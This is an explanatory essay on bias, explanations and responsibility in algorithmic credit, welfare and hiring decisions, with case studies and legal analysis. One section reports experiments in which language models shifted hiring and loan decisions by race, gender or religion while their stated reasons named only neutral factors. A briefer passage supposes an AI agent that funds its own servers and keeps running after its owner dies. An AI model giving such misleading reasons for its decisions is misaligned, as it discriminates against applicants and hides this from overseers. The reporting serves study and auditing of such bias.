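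For a sick Black patient whom the program passed over, a feature attribution might have listed her low medical bills and few visits to specialists. Both would have been true and sounded like sensible reasons not to offer her more care. An attribution divides up the score without checking whether the score measures the right thing. The patient needed to know that "risk" meant expected cost. Even a specialist might have missed the problem, since *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional check as a reliable and well-measured quantity.

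Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same patients. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The program referred many patients to doctors for a decision, so doctors could in principle have corrected the original scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, hardly more than the 18.3% that would have resulted from choosing at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

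### Two histories behind the same letter

Suppose members of Mira's ethnic group have lived at their current address for two years on average, perhaps because landlords offer them only short leases. The average for another group is seven years. The bank's rule gives 2 points per year, so Mira's group scores 10 points lower on average, other things being equal. If the bank gives "short time at address" as a reason for refusing her, the explanation is faithful.

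But Mira can't tell from the explanation why a year at an address is worth 2 points. Here are two possible histories of the bank's old loans, each with 1,000 borrowers from Group A, which averages seven years at an address, and 1,000 from Group B, which is Mira's. A short stay means less than three years.

| Borrowers | Number | Defaults if moving is the risk | Defaults if past treatment is the cause |
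|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, short stay | 200 | 24 (12%) | 8 (4%) |
| Group B, short stay | 800 | 96 (12%) | 112 (14%) |
| Group A, long stay | 800 | 48 (6%) | 32 (4%) |
| Group B, long stay | 200 | 12 (6%) | 28 (14%) |

In the first history, people who have moved recently default twice as often as others, whichever group they belong to. In the second, moving makes no difference, and Group B defaults more because the bank used to charge them higher interest. In both histories, 120 of the 1,000 borrowers who moved recently default, compared with 60 of the 1,000 who didn't. An algorithm trained on addresses but not groups will learn the same weight either way, so Mira will get the same letter. In the second history, members of Group A who have just moved also lose points, although only 4% of them default.

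Mira couldn't learn from any explanation of her refusal which history is true. Fifty test applications wouldn't help either, because the rule is the same in both histories and would give the same answers. To find out, the bank has to break its figures down by group.

Mira would need figures for each group even to find out whether the bank refuses her group more often than others. European law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage without an objective justification. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that the person affected has to show the disproportionate effect, but that someone refused on a bank's website cannot see who else is refused. One refusal is not evidence of a pattern, so Derek Mobley cited more than a hundred rejections when he sued the software company Workday over its screening tools.

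The last column of the table shows that Group B defaults more often, but not that high interest was the reason. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus explain in a 2020 article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that many causal stories can fit the same data. Researchers need experiments or expert knowledge to choose between them. The bank could start by checking whether members of Group B who paid normal interest also defaulted more often.

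The first history would not prove that the rule is fair, either. If people default after moving because moving is expensive, and Group B moves often because landlords discriminate, then the risk to the bank is real but results from an injustice. Whether the bank may hold that risk against Mira is a moral question that can't be settled with statistics.

### Whether explanations help people notice bias

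An explanation might at least work as a warning when a model relies on something absurd, as it did for the inventors of LIME when a model relied on the word "Posting". But they were experts looking for faults, unlike most people who work with a model.

Jabbour and colleagues tested this on 457 clinicians in a randomised study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The clinicians read short descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged the likely causes. Some saw only an AI model's predictions, while others also saw image-based explanations. In half the cases with AI, the model was systematically biased.

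| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the true effect could plausibly range from a small harm to a benefit of up to 7 points. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations clearly showed that the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased. A clinician who doesn't suspect a fault may take a strange highlight as a sign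 that the model detected something she missed. Training or explanations in words might help.

Other experiments suggest that explanations change judgments less than the predictions they accompany do. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, not a significant improvement. That study did not involve a biased model. In hiring, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés using simulated AI that favored candidates of certain races. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

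Explanations can make a biased system look fairer. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports that students judged simplified decision trees to be fairer than explanations of a complex model, although the decisions were equally biased. This is a problem for using readable models to expose discrimination, because a model that makes it easier for an auditor to find bias may merely reassure a member of the public.

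### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

Bias can affect explanations as well as decisions. LIME's approximation can be worse for some groups than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) compared how well LIME's simple models reproduced the original decisions across groups. The largest gap between a group and the average ranged from 0.1% to 21.4% across cases. SHAP showed no gaps when it used every feature, as expected, because its contributions add up to the score. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the explanation to some of the features, as people often do to make explanations more useful.

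The disadvantaged group isn't always a minority. The survey on fairness of explanations describes image classifiers whose explanations were less accurate for men. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) notes that balancing the number of people from each group in the sample can narrow the gap, which suggests that LIME's problem is partly missing data.

If a bank's model makes more mistakes about Mira's group and LIME describes the model less accurately for that group, the people with the most reason to contest decisions get the least reliable explanations. A bank that reports only the average faithfulness of its explanations could miss this. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that post-hoc explanations can also be made to present a discriminatory model as fair, since they may fail to show that it relies on sensitive attributes.

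### Language models that leave out the real reason

Language models can discriminate while giving reasons that sound entirely professional. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to decide which job applicants to interview, and varied only the signs of race and gender in the résumés. They also instructed the models not to discriminate, which worked in a simple version of the test. But when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, with the models favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

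The models' stated reasons never mentioned race or gender, even in the 63 résumés that Karvonen and Marks examined most closely, for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signals changed. Removing names would not have been enough to prevent this bias, because some models also reacted to college alumni networks. They favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

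In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such hidden influences. Their software proposes a characteristic that might matter, writes two versions of each application that differ only in that characteristic, and compares the decisions. It reports a hidden bias if the characteristic shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the model cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions.

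In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It refused one, citing his debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem, and approved the other, saying that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. A refused applicant who checked the explanation against his file would have found that the ratio was correct.

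The direction of these biases varies across studies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen models and found that ten significantly favoured women, by up to 5.8 percentage points, while the oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for men and women with identical work histories, and the estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men. Part of that gap came from descriptions the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found little or no name-based bias in four models.

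An employer can't infer from these results how its own system will behave, especially since small changes to the instructions made such a difference in Karvonen and Marks's tests. It has to run paired applications through the system as it is set up, and it needs many pairs because a language model may answer the same question differently the second time. Reading the model's reasons can't replace this testing. Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model itself. They located the patterns in its internal activity that correspond to race and gender and set them to a neutral value, which kept the gaps below 2.5%.

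### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, often demanding tens of thousands of euros back. Many lost their savings or their homes, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Among other methods, the authority used a model that scored each claim's risk of being incorrect. One of the model's features was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff checked the claims with the highest scores but were not told why the scores were high. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

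Explanations would have done some good here. A faithful attribution would have listed nationality among the reasons for a high score, and people would have seen that this was wrong without knowing any statistics. Staff might have ignored it, as the clinicians ignored bone density, but a parent's lawyer would have raised it.

Even so, removing nationality might not have made the model fair, because low income or other features could have acted as proxies for it. Much of the harm also happened after the scoring. The authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit over minor errors, such as a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and for years the courts allowed this. Parents who asked for their files received largely blacked-out pages. With a perfect explanation of the score, they would have learned why someone had looked at their claim, but not why they had to repay a year's benefit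 over a small mistake.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

The city of Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The designers chose a type of model that lets people see how much each feature contributes. They used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender, age and obvious proxies such as postal codes. They trained the model on data from about 3,400 earlier investigations.

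The city tested the model and found that it wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The designers gave some training cases more weight to correct this, and the gap shrank. In 2023 the city tried the new version on real applications, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned the project later that year.

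The trial had few applicants, so the reversal may have been partly chance. But the case is a good test of what readable models can do, because Smart Check had almost everything that critics of opaque models ask for. An applicant could have received a complete and faithful account of her score, and it would have mentioned only ordinary facts about her finances and her history with the welfare office. The city found the bias both times by comparing wrongly flagged applicants across groups. Smart Check's training data also had the same gap as a bank's, since they included results only for people whom somebody had decided to investigate.

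### What to tell people about the data

At present, Mira's letter would cover only the data about her. A better explanation would include which years the old loans came from, what exactly the rule predicts, and which groups had too few borrowers for reliable results. It would also state that the bank knows only how accepted applicants repaid, whether the bank has compared refusals and mistakes across groups, and what it found. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* suggests asking whether the target is an appropriate proxy for what patients need. A lender could ask a similar question, because a model that predicts one late payment in the first year may be a poor guide to who will eventually repay.

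Few applicants would read all this, so the bank could publish most of it and put only two or three sentences in the letter, such as "We give points for time at an address because borrowers who had moved recently defaulted more often between 2015 and 2022. We have checked that this holds within each ethnic group." If the bank couldn't truthfully write the second sentence, Mira would have learned that either it hadn't checked or the pattern didn't hold within every group.

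A bank could still choose whichever comparison makes it look best. The health program would have passed a fairness test based on cost, because it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. The bank therefore needs to publish the measure it used and enough detail for outsiders to calculate others.

### Checking for bias takes sensitive data

To compare groups, the bank has to know which group each person belongs to. Obermeyer and colleagues could do their study only because the hospital had asked patients about their race. Many organisations have no such records, and the law often discourages them from collecting any. The GDPR normally forbids organisations to process data about ethnicity, religion or health, although the AI Act allows some use of such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. American lenders must ask mortgage applicants about their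 race but generally may not ask other borrowers.

There is good reason for the restrictions. In the Dutch scandal, the tax authority had data on nationality and used it against people. Applicants may also reasonably fear that a bank that asks about their ethnicity will take the answer into account.

But a bank that doesn't collect the data can still discriminate through proxies, and the discrimination will be harder for anyone to notice, including the bank. The Dutch case is a much stronger argument against letting a model or a caseworker see someone's nationality than against letting an auditor see it. The bank could send its decisions and repayment records to a national statistics office, which would add ethnicity from its own records and return only totals, like those in the table of the two histories, so the bank would never learn Mira's ethnicity. Where no such records exist, the bank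 could pay an independent body to survey a sample of applicants, but the people with the most reason to distrust banks may be the least willing to answer, and the check would then miss them too.

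## Answerability, blame and the responsibility gap

Suppose the missed payment in Mira's file did belong to someone else with her name. The bank has explained its rule, corrected her score to 74 and given her the loan, three months late. She may understand all this and still want to know who is responsible for the mistake, a question that can mean several things.

### Four notions of responsibility

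A person is answerable for something if others can rightly ask her for her reasons. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* takes this to mean explaining the good she saw in what she did, which a mere eyewitness could not do. Accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliamentary committee. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) adopts Mark Bovens's definition, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A person is blameworthy if she did wrong and had no justification or excuse. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, and a person can be liable without having done anything wrong.

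A manager who knowingly approved a faulty model could be responsible in all four ways. But each can also occur without the others.

| Notion | A case without the other three |
|---|---|
| Answerability | A careful lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The law requires nothing of him, but the parents can rightly ask him what happened. |
| Accountability | A director who joined the bank last week must explain its old refusals to a regulator, which can remove her if she does so badly. |
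| Blameworthiness | An analyst knowingly hid a flaw in the model. He died before anyone found it, and it is too late to claim against his estate. |
| Liability | The bank's insurer has to compensate an applicant whom the bank wrongly refused. |

The lorry driver example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, and Kiener builds his account on it. The new director is the least clear example, because a regulator would normally question her only if someone at the bank was answerable for the refusals.

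### Matthias's argument

The idea of a responsibility gap dates from 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Nobody can sufficiently control or predict what a learning machine does.
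3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible.

Matthias takes the claim about the machine for granted and spends most of the paper on control. The manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

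This division fails when a machine keeps learning after the sale. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. The long wait wasn't a defect in the usual sense either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but can't use that proof to predict any particular wait.

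Mira's bank, by contrast, fitted its rule to the old loans once and has not changed it since, so anyone with the formula can predict every applicant's score. A neural network is harder to predict, but a bank can still test one on as many applications as it likes before using it. Matthias's argument fits a credit model that retrains itself every night much better than one that a bank trains once and then tests.

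### Answering for what one could not control

Kiener argues that not all responsibility requires control and foresight. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it. The lorry driver meets both conditions even though he did nothing wrong.

The argument for this draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when someone fails to act on a reason, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A father who fails to take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can no longer save the child, but he can acknowledge his part and assure the parents that he took care. Dismissing the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would disrespect them. His answer may simply be that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control.

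Kiener argues that when AI causes harm, there is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. After a self-driving vehicle crashes, the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and user might all have to answer for it. Other philosophers, such as David Shoemaker, disagree because they think people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and a lorry driver's accident does not.

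Kiener's view of what the driver owes the parents is persuasive, but it doesn't refute Matthias on blame. A dozen people could have to answer for a harm that nobody deserves blame for. Having many answerable people would also create a problem for Mira, since each could refer her to the next. Kiener accepts that having so many is hard to deal with in practice.

### The decision to use the system

The claim that nobody has enough control seems weaker once we consider the decision to use the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a manager at a carmaker can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road if she knew that nobody could predict its behaviour well enough. They are less sure about developers, who have less power over such decisions.

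Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but adds that there may be no safer lift to sell. He also points out that statistics cannot guarantee that a machine will make no errors. That is true, but if a bank expects to refuse 60 good applicants in every thousand and gives them no way to complain, it can hardly excuse itself by saying that it didn't know Mira would be one of them.

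Some harm will remain even when everyone has taken reasonable care. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare it to the collapse of a bridge that nobody could reasonably have prevented. They accept such gaps in blame if the risk is as low as technology allows and no individual bears too much of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves engineers to decide what counts as reasonable care. Courts have become less willing to let doctors set that standard in medical negligence cases, and there is no obvious reason to trust designers of credit models more than doctors to set their own.

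### Holding the machine responsible

Other replies question the assumption that a machine cannot be responsible. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) suggest giving some AI systems a legal status like that of ships. Under maritime law, a court can seize and sell a ship to pay for the harm it caused, which is useful when the owners are abroad or hide behind shell companies. Similarly, if an AI agent earned money to pay for its own servers and kept running after its owner died, a court could seize its funds. In either case, the court need not believe that the ship or the agent is conscious.

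Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that language models trained on human ratings cannot be governed by norms. Training combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into one number, which the model learns to maximise. Sarma concludes that the model can weigh a violation against other things but can never treat it as forbidden. But a system's training may not limit what it can do afterwards in this way. Even if Sarma is right, the argument doesn't count against the ship model, because a ship isn't governed by norms either.

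This kind of legal status would help Mira little. The bank can be found and has money, so making its software liable would mainly protect the bank. She also wants reasons, and a court could not get them by seizing a server.

### Whether a gap would matter

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, thinks the whole debate rests on a confusion. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as a dilemma. If we can trace a harm to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame, demanding that someone be responsible is a mistake, so there is still no gap.

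The conclusion in the second half of the dilemma is too hasty, because Mira can reasonably want someone to put things right even if nobody deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that people who can legitimately escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm, which is a problem whether or not we call it a gap.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is also more optimistic than Matthias. According to Champagne's *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Königs accepts that autonomous robots create gaps but denies that this has to be a problem. Champagne replies that a responsibility gap which troubles nobody makes as little sense as a calamity which bothers nobody. This reply settles little beyond how to use the word “gap”. If a gap is bad by definition, Königs can ask whether the cases in which nobody is to blame are gaps.

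Danaher goes further, arguing that we should welcome some gaps. Suppose a doctor can save an 80-year-old patient or a 50-year-old one, but not both. Whichever she chooses, something morally important is lost. People cope with such choices by convincing themselves that they were not tragic, by passing them to others, or by making them and living with the consequences. Passing the choice to a machine could spare everyone that burden, but only if we accept that nobody is responsible for the result. Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile.

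Mira's case differs from the doctor's because the bank could have corrected her file without sacrificing another applicant. A charity with only enough money for one of two desperate families would be a better example. Even then, the family that got nothing could reasonably ask who chose the machine's criteria, and that person would have an answer to give.

### Four gaps and what explanations can do

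Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think participants in the debate have treated several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps, which the table applies to Mira's case.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | Could explanations close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone involved could reasonably say that they did not foresee the refusal | Partly, if the bank studies them before using the model |
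| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part to others | The loan officer cannot say why she confirmed the refusal | Largely |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain themselves to a forum | A state lender cannot explain a rule that its contractor keeps secret | Partly, if a forum can demand them |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and act on it | The designers think that errors are the bank's concern | No |

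They argue that explainable software is neither sufficient nor always necessary to close these gaps. An explanation given after a refusal does not show that anyone could have foreseen the refusal. A military commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable can be culpable for using it, even if nobody can explain how it works.

Case officers in public agencies used to meet citizens and had considerable discretion. Much of that discretion has passed to the programmers who translate statutes into code and the analysts who manage the data, and their work rarely faces public scrutiny. Even a perfect feature attribution would not show that a programmer had misread the statute, so the agency would also have to publish how it interpreted the law and who approved the interpretation.

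### Many hands

In a responsibility gap, nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. In the problem of many hands, some people may well be responsible, but so many contributed to the outcome that it is hard to tell who. Large bureaucracies had this problem long before AI. The problem of many hands can also lead to a responsibility gap if every contribution was too small or too innocent to deserve blame.

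Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, precisely define the difference between a responsibility gap and diffusion of responsibility. They consider people who each act once, in a fixed order, knowing what the others have already done. A person is responsible for a bad outcome if she had an option that would have prevented it whatever the others did. There is a gap if the bad outcome occurs and nobody is responsible in this sense, and diffusion if more than one person is.

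Suppose that three people act in turn before the bank refuses Mira. The designer sets the penalty for a missed payment at either 10 points or 4. The bank sets the cut-off at 70 or 60. Finally, a clerk either leaves the wrong entry in her file or removes it. With the smaller penalty she would score exactly 70, with the lower cut-off her 64 would be enough, and without the wrong entry she would score 74. Therefore,

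**Refused = (penalty is 10) and (cut-off is 70) and (entry stays)**

Each of the three could have guaranteed her the loan, so all of them are responsible, and this is a case of diffusion. It has the same structure as an example Jiang and Naumov use, in which two factories pollute a river and the fish would have survived if either had refrained. Diffusion means there are more people to hold responsible, but it also lets each of them blame the others.

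Now suppose the clerk cannot change the file, the designer can choose only between 10 points and 7, and the bank can choose only between 70 and 66.

| Penalty | Mira's score | Cut-off 70 | Cut-off 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | Refused | Refused |
| 7 | 67 | Refused | Approved |

If the designer chooses 10, the bank can no longer help Mira. But choosing 7 would not have guaranteed her the loan, because the bank might still have chosen 70. Neither the designer nor the bank is responsible, so there is a responsibility gap, even though the rule is simple and everyone can predict its result. If the designer chooses 7 and the bank then chooses 70, the bank alone is responsible. Jiang and Naumov's example of this pattern is a prisoner on death row who is spared only if both a clemency board and the governor agree.

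The bank could close the gap by letting the clerk remove wrong entries, because the last person to act could then always prevent the refusal. But this might make a junior employee responsible for a system she barely controls, a situation the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

The definition covers only the power to prevent an outcome, not knowledge or fault. In the first version of the example, the designer chose 10 points because the old loans supported it, and had never heard of Mira. The clerk left a mistake she was supposed to correct. Both are responsible in Jiang and Naumov's sense, but only the clerk seems to deserve blame. The gap in the second version also depends on the definition. The designer made the refusal certain by choosing 10 points, which is enough for responsibility under a different notion that Jiang and Naumov mention.

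They also prove that it is hard to check a large organisation for a responsibility gap or for diffusion of responsibility. Ruling out a gap means showing that, for every combination of choices that ends badly, someone had an option that would have prevented the bad outcome whatever the others did. This problem is Π₃-complete, and checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete. Computer scientists know no efficient general method for either. With three people who have two options each, though, there are only eight combinations to check.

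### Robodebt

Vredenburgh's example of a flawed rule, the Australian programme that averaged welfare recipients' yearly incomes, became known as Robodebt. Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, her income was 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits. People in her position had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

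Robodebt involved no machine learning, and anyone who understood the rule could predict whom it would wrong. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averages in this way would be unlawful without new legislation. Officials therefore did not have the excuse that Matthias's lift manufacturer had. But the programme ran from 2015 until late 2019 and affected hundreds of thousands of people.

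The main failure was in public accountability. Members of a tribunal began overturning individual debts in 2017, but the tribunal did not publish these decisions. The government did not appeal, so no higher court considered the method. The government did not concede that a debt based on averaging was unlawful until November 2019, in a case a claimant had brought in the Federal Court. In 2020 it agreed to settle a class action without admitting liability.

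A royal commission, an inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, finally questioned ministers and officials in public. In its 2023 report, the commission called the programme "neither fair nor legal" and recommended referring several people for possible civil or criminal proceedings. In 2024 an official investigation found that twelve current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct. The victims therefore received money years before there was any finding against named officials.

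By Jiang and Naumov's definition, Robodebt looks more like diffusion than a gap, because several ministers and senior officials could have stopped it, though the employees who answered the phones could not. An accurate explanation of the averaging rule would have helped recipients challenge their debts, but it would not have revealed who had received the legal advice and what they did with it. The public learned that because the commission could demand the documents.

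### Whether explaining makes anyone answerable

Kiener distinguishes answerability from the ability to explain a system. The bank's software can show that a missed payment lowered Mira's score by ten points without anyone giving a reason for using the rule. A manager who doesn't know how a neural network works can still say why the bank bought it, what tests she saw and what she will do about the error. That would be an answer, though perhaps not a good one. An explanation of the system can still help people find the right person to ask, such as someone at the credit bureau in Mira's case.

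A contract can also make someone answerable for a check they may never have made. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) studied 121 published documents about AI tools that write software. One company's terms made the user responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions, while its documentation described a product that evaluated them itself and recorded an approval. None of the documents collected described a record showing that the user had done the check. Farrag and Saber studied what companies publish, not what programmers do, so some users may check carefully and leave no trace.

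A bank could have the same problem if its records showed only that a loan officer had clicked "confirm". If someone asked the officer about Mira a year later, she would probably have to invent her reasons. She could give a better answer if she had written a sentence at the time about what she had checked. But if the bank required this for every refusal, its officers would soon write the same sentence every time.

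### Explanations that shift the blame

Explanations may even draw attention away from the people who should answer for a decision. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) describes how post-hoc explanations could shift perceived responsibility from designers to the algorithm or to the person the decision is about.

People may shift blame to the algorithm because they base blame partly on an agent's reasons. An algorithm that seems to give reasons may also seem to have acted intentionally. Explanations can also make the algorithm seem more capable than it is, and people tend to blame whoever they think could have prevented a harm.

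An explanation may make the decision subject appear responsible because it seems to give her control. The clearest example is a counterfactual such as "With a clean payment record you would have been approved", which suggests that Mira should have paid on time, although she did. Lima and colleagues add that this control is often illusory because applicants cannot act on some of the advice.

They also warn that designers could exploit both effects, because designers choose what an explanation contains. They recommend models that people can read, which keep the designers' choices visible, and explanations that do not present the algorithm as an agent. They also want designers to test explanations on the people who will receive them.

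Lima and colleagues based this argument on earlier research, which had shown that people blame algorithms but not that explanations increase this blame. In one study they cite, people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha tested the effect of explanations in three studies with 1,153 participants, reported in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023). Whether a system was explainable did not affect how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users.

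This is fairly good evidence against the idea that explanations in general shift blame to machines. It doesn't show whether they shift blame to decision subjects, or whether the wording matters. Researchers could test both by giving people one of two versions of the same refusal. One would read "The system refused you because you missed a payment." The other would read "We refused you because our records show a missed payment, and our credit director set the penalty for that at ten points." The second version is no harder to write, and it gives Mira a record to dispute and a person to ask.

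## How the law divides responsibility between designers and deployers

Mira will take her complaint to the bank, because it is the only company she has dealt with. But if the bank bought its rule from an analytics firm, it may not know why the rule deducts ten points for a missed payment. The firm knows, but it has never heard of Mira and has no contract with her. The law has to settle whether the bank can use its ignorance as a defence and whether Mira can pursue the firm directly.

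### Suppliers behind suppliers

Often more than two companies are involved. A lender might rent a scoring service that runs on another company's servers, reads payslips with a third company's language model and takes payment records from a credit bureau. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argue that in such cases the companies produce the outcome together, which spreads responsibility among them. They also describe an "accountability horizon", beyond which a company cannot see who else is in the chain. Mira's bank would know the scoring service it pays, but perhaps not whose language model read her payslip. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that few researchers have documented how these companies are connected in practice.

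According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), suppliers tend not to share what they know about risks, probably for commercial reasons, and sometimes don't realise that they have created one. A risk can also arise only when someone combines their products. Suppose the language model reports monthly income but the scoring service requires yearly income. Mira's 40,000 euros a year would enter the formula as 3,333 euros, and she would score about 46 instead of 64, although both products were working as their makers intended.

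Companies use contracts to decide which of them pays for such failures. A supplier can cap its liability, refuse to promise that its software is accurate, or require the customer to cover any damages it has to pay (an indemnity). Suppose Mira borrowed elsewhere during the three months she waited for her loan and paid 300 euros more in interest than the bank would have charged. If the analytics firm's contract caps its liability at one year's fees of 60,000 euros, the firm pays for 200 people like her and the bank pays for the rest. A large bank might negotiate a higher cap, but a small lender usually has to accept the standard terms. Mira never signed the contract, so it can't take away her rights, but it affects how much each company spends on preventing mistakes.

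### When the score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she went to court.

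The GDPR requires an explanation only from a company that makes an automated decision, and SCHUFA denied making one. If SCHUFA was right, OQ had nobody to ask for an explanation of the score. The bank might have made an automated decision, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*. It held that the word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low, so the automated calculation affected OQ significantly. A scoring company therefore makes an automated decision itself if its customer "draws strongly" on the score. If the score counted only as preparation, companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

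The ruling gave people a right to information and also meant that SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions in Article 22 to go on producing such scores. The German court seriously doubted that the existing German statute provided one, because it regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. The new Section 37a is the German legislature's replacement.

Lenders can no longer assume that a score becomes a human decision because an employee signs the refusal. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* stresses that the ruling covers scores that banks follow in almost every case, even if people take part in the decision. The Court did not have to decide what the bank owed OQ, but a bank that wants to stay outside Article 22 would be wise to give real weight to evidence besides the score.

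Oddly, the ruling makes SCHUFA's duties depend on how other companies use its scores. SCHUFA can ask these customers about their use, or limit it by contract, but it can't watch their loan officers at work.

The ruling also doesn't cover every designer. SCHUFA calculates scores about named people. If the analytics firm instead sells Mira's bank a program that the bank runs on its own computers, the firm never handles her data and has no duties to her under the GDPR, even though it knows as much about the weights as it would if it sold finished scores.

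### What the AI Act makes designers pass on

The AI Act gives designers duties in both situations. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document it and show that it meets the Act's requirements. These duties start in December 2027. CMS explains that a system on the market by then can stay there without meeting them as long as its design doesn't change, so the duties might not apply to the bank's rule for years.

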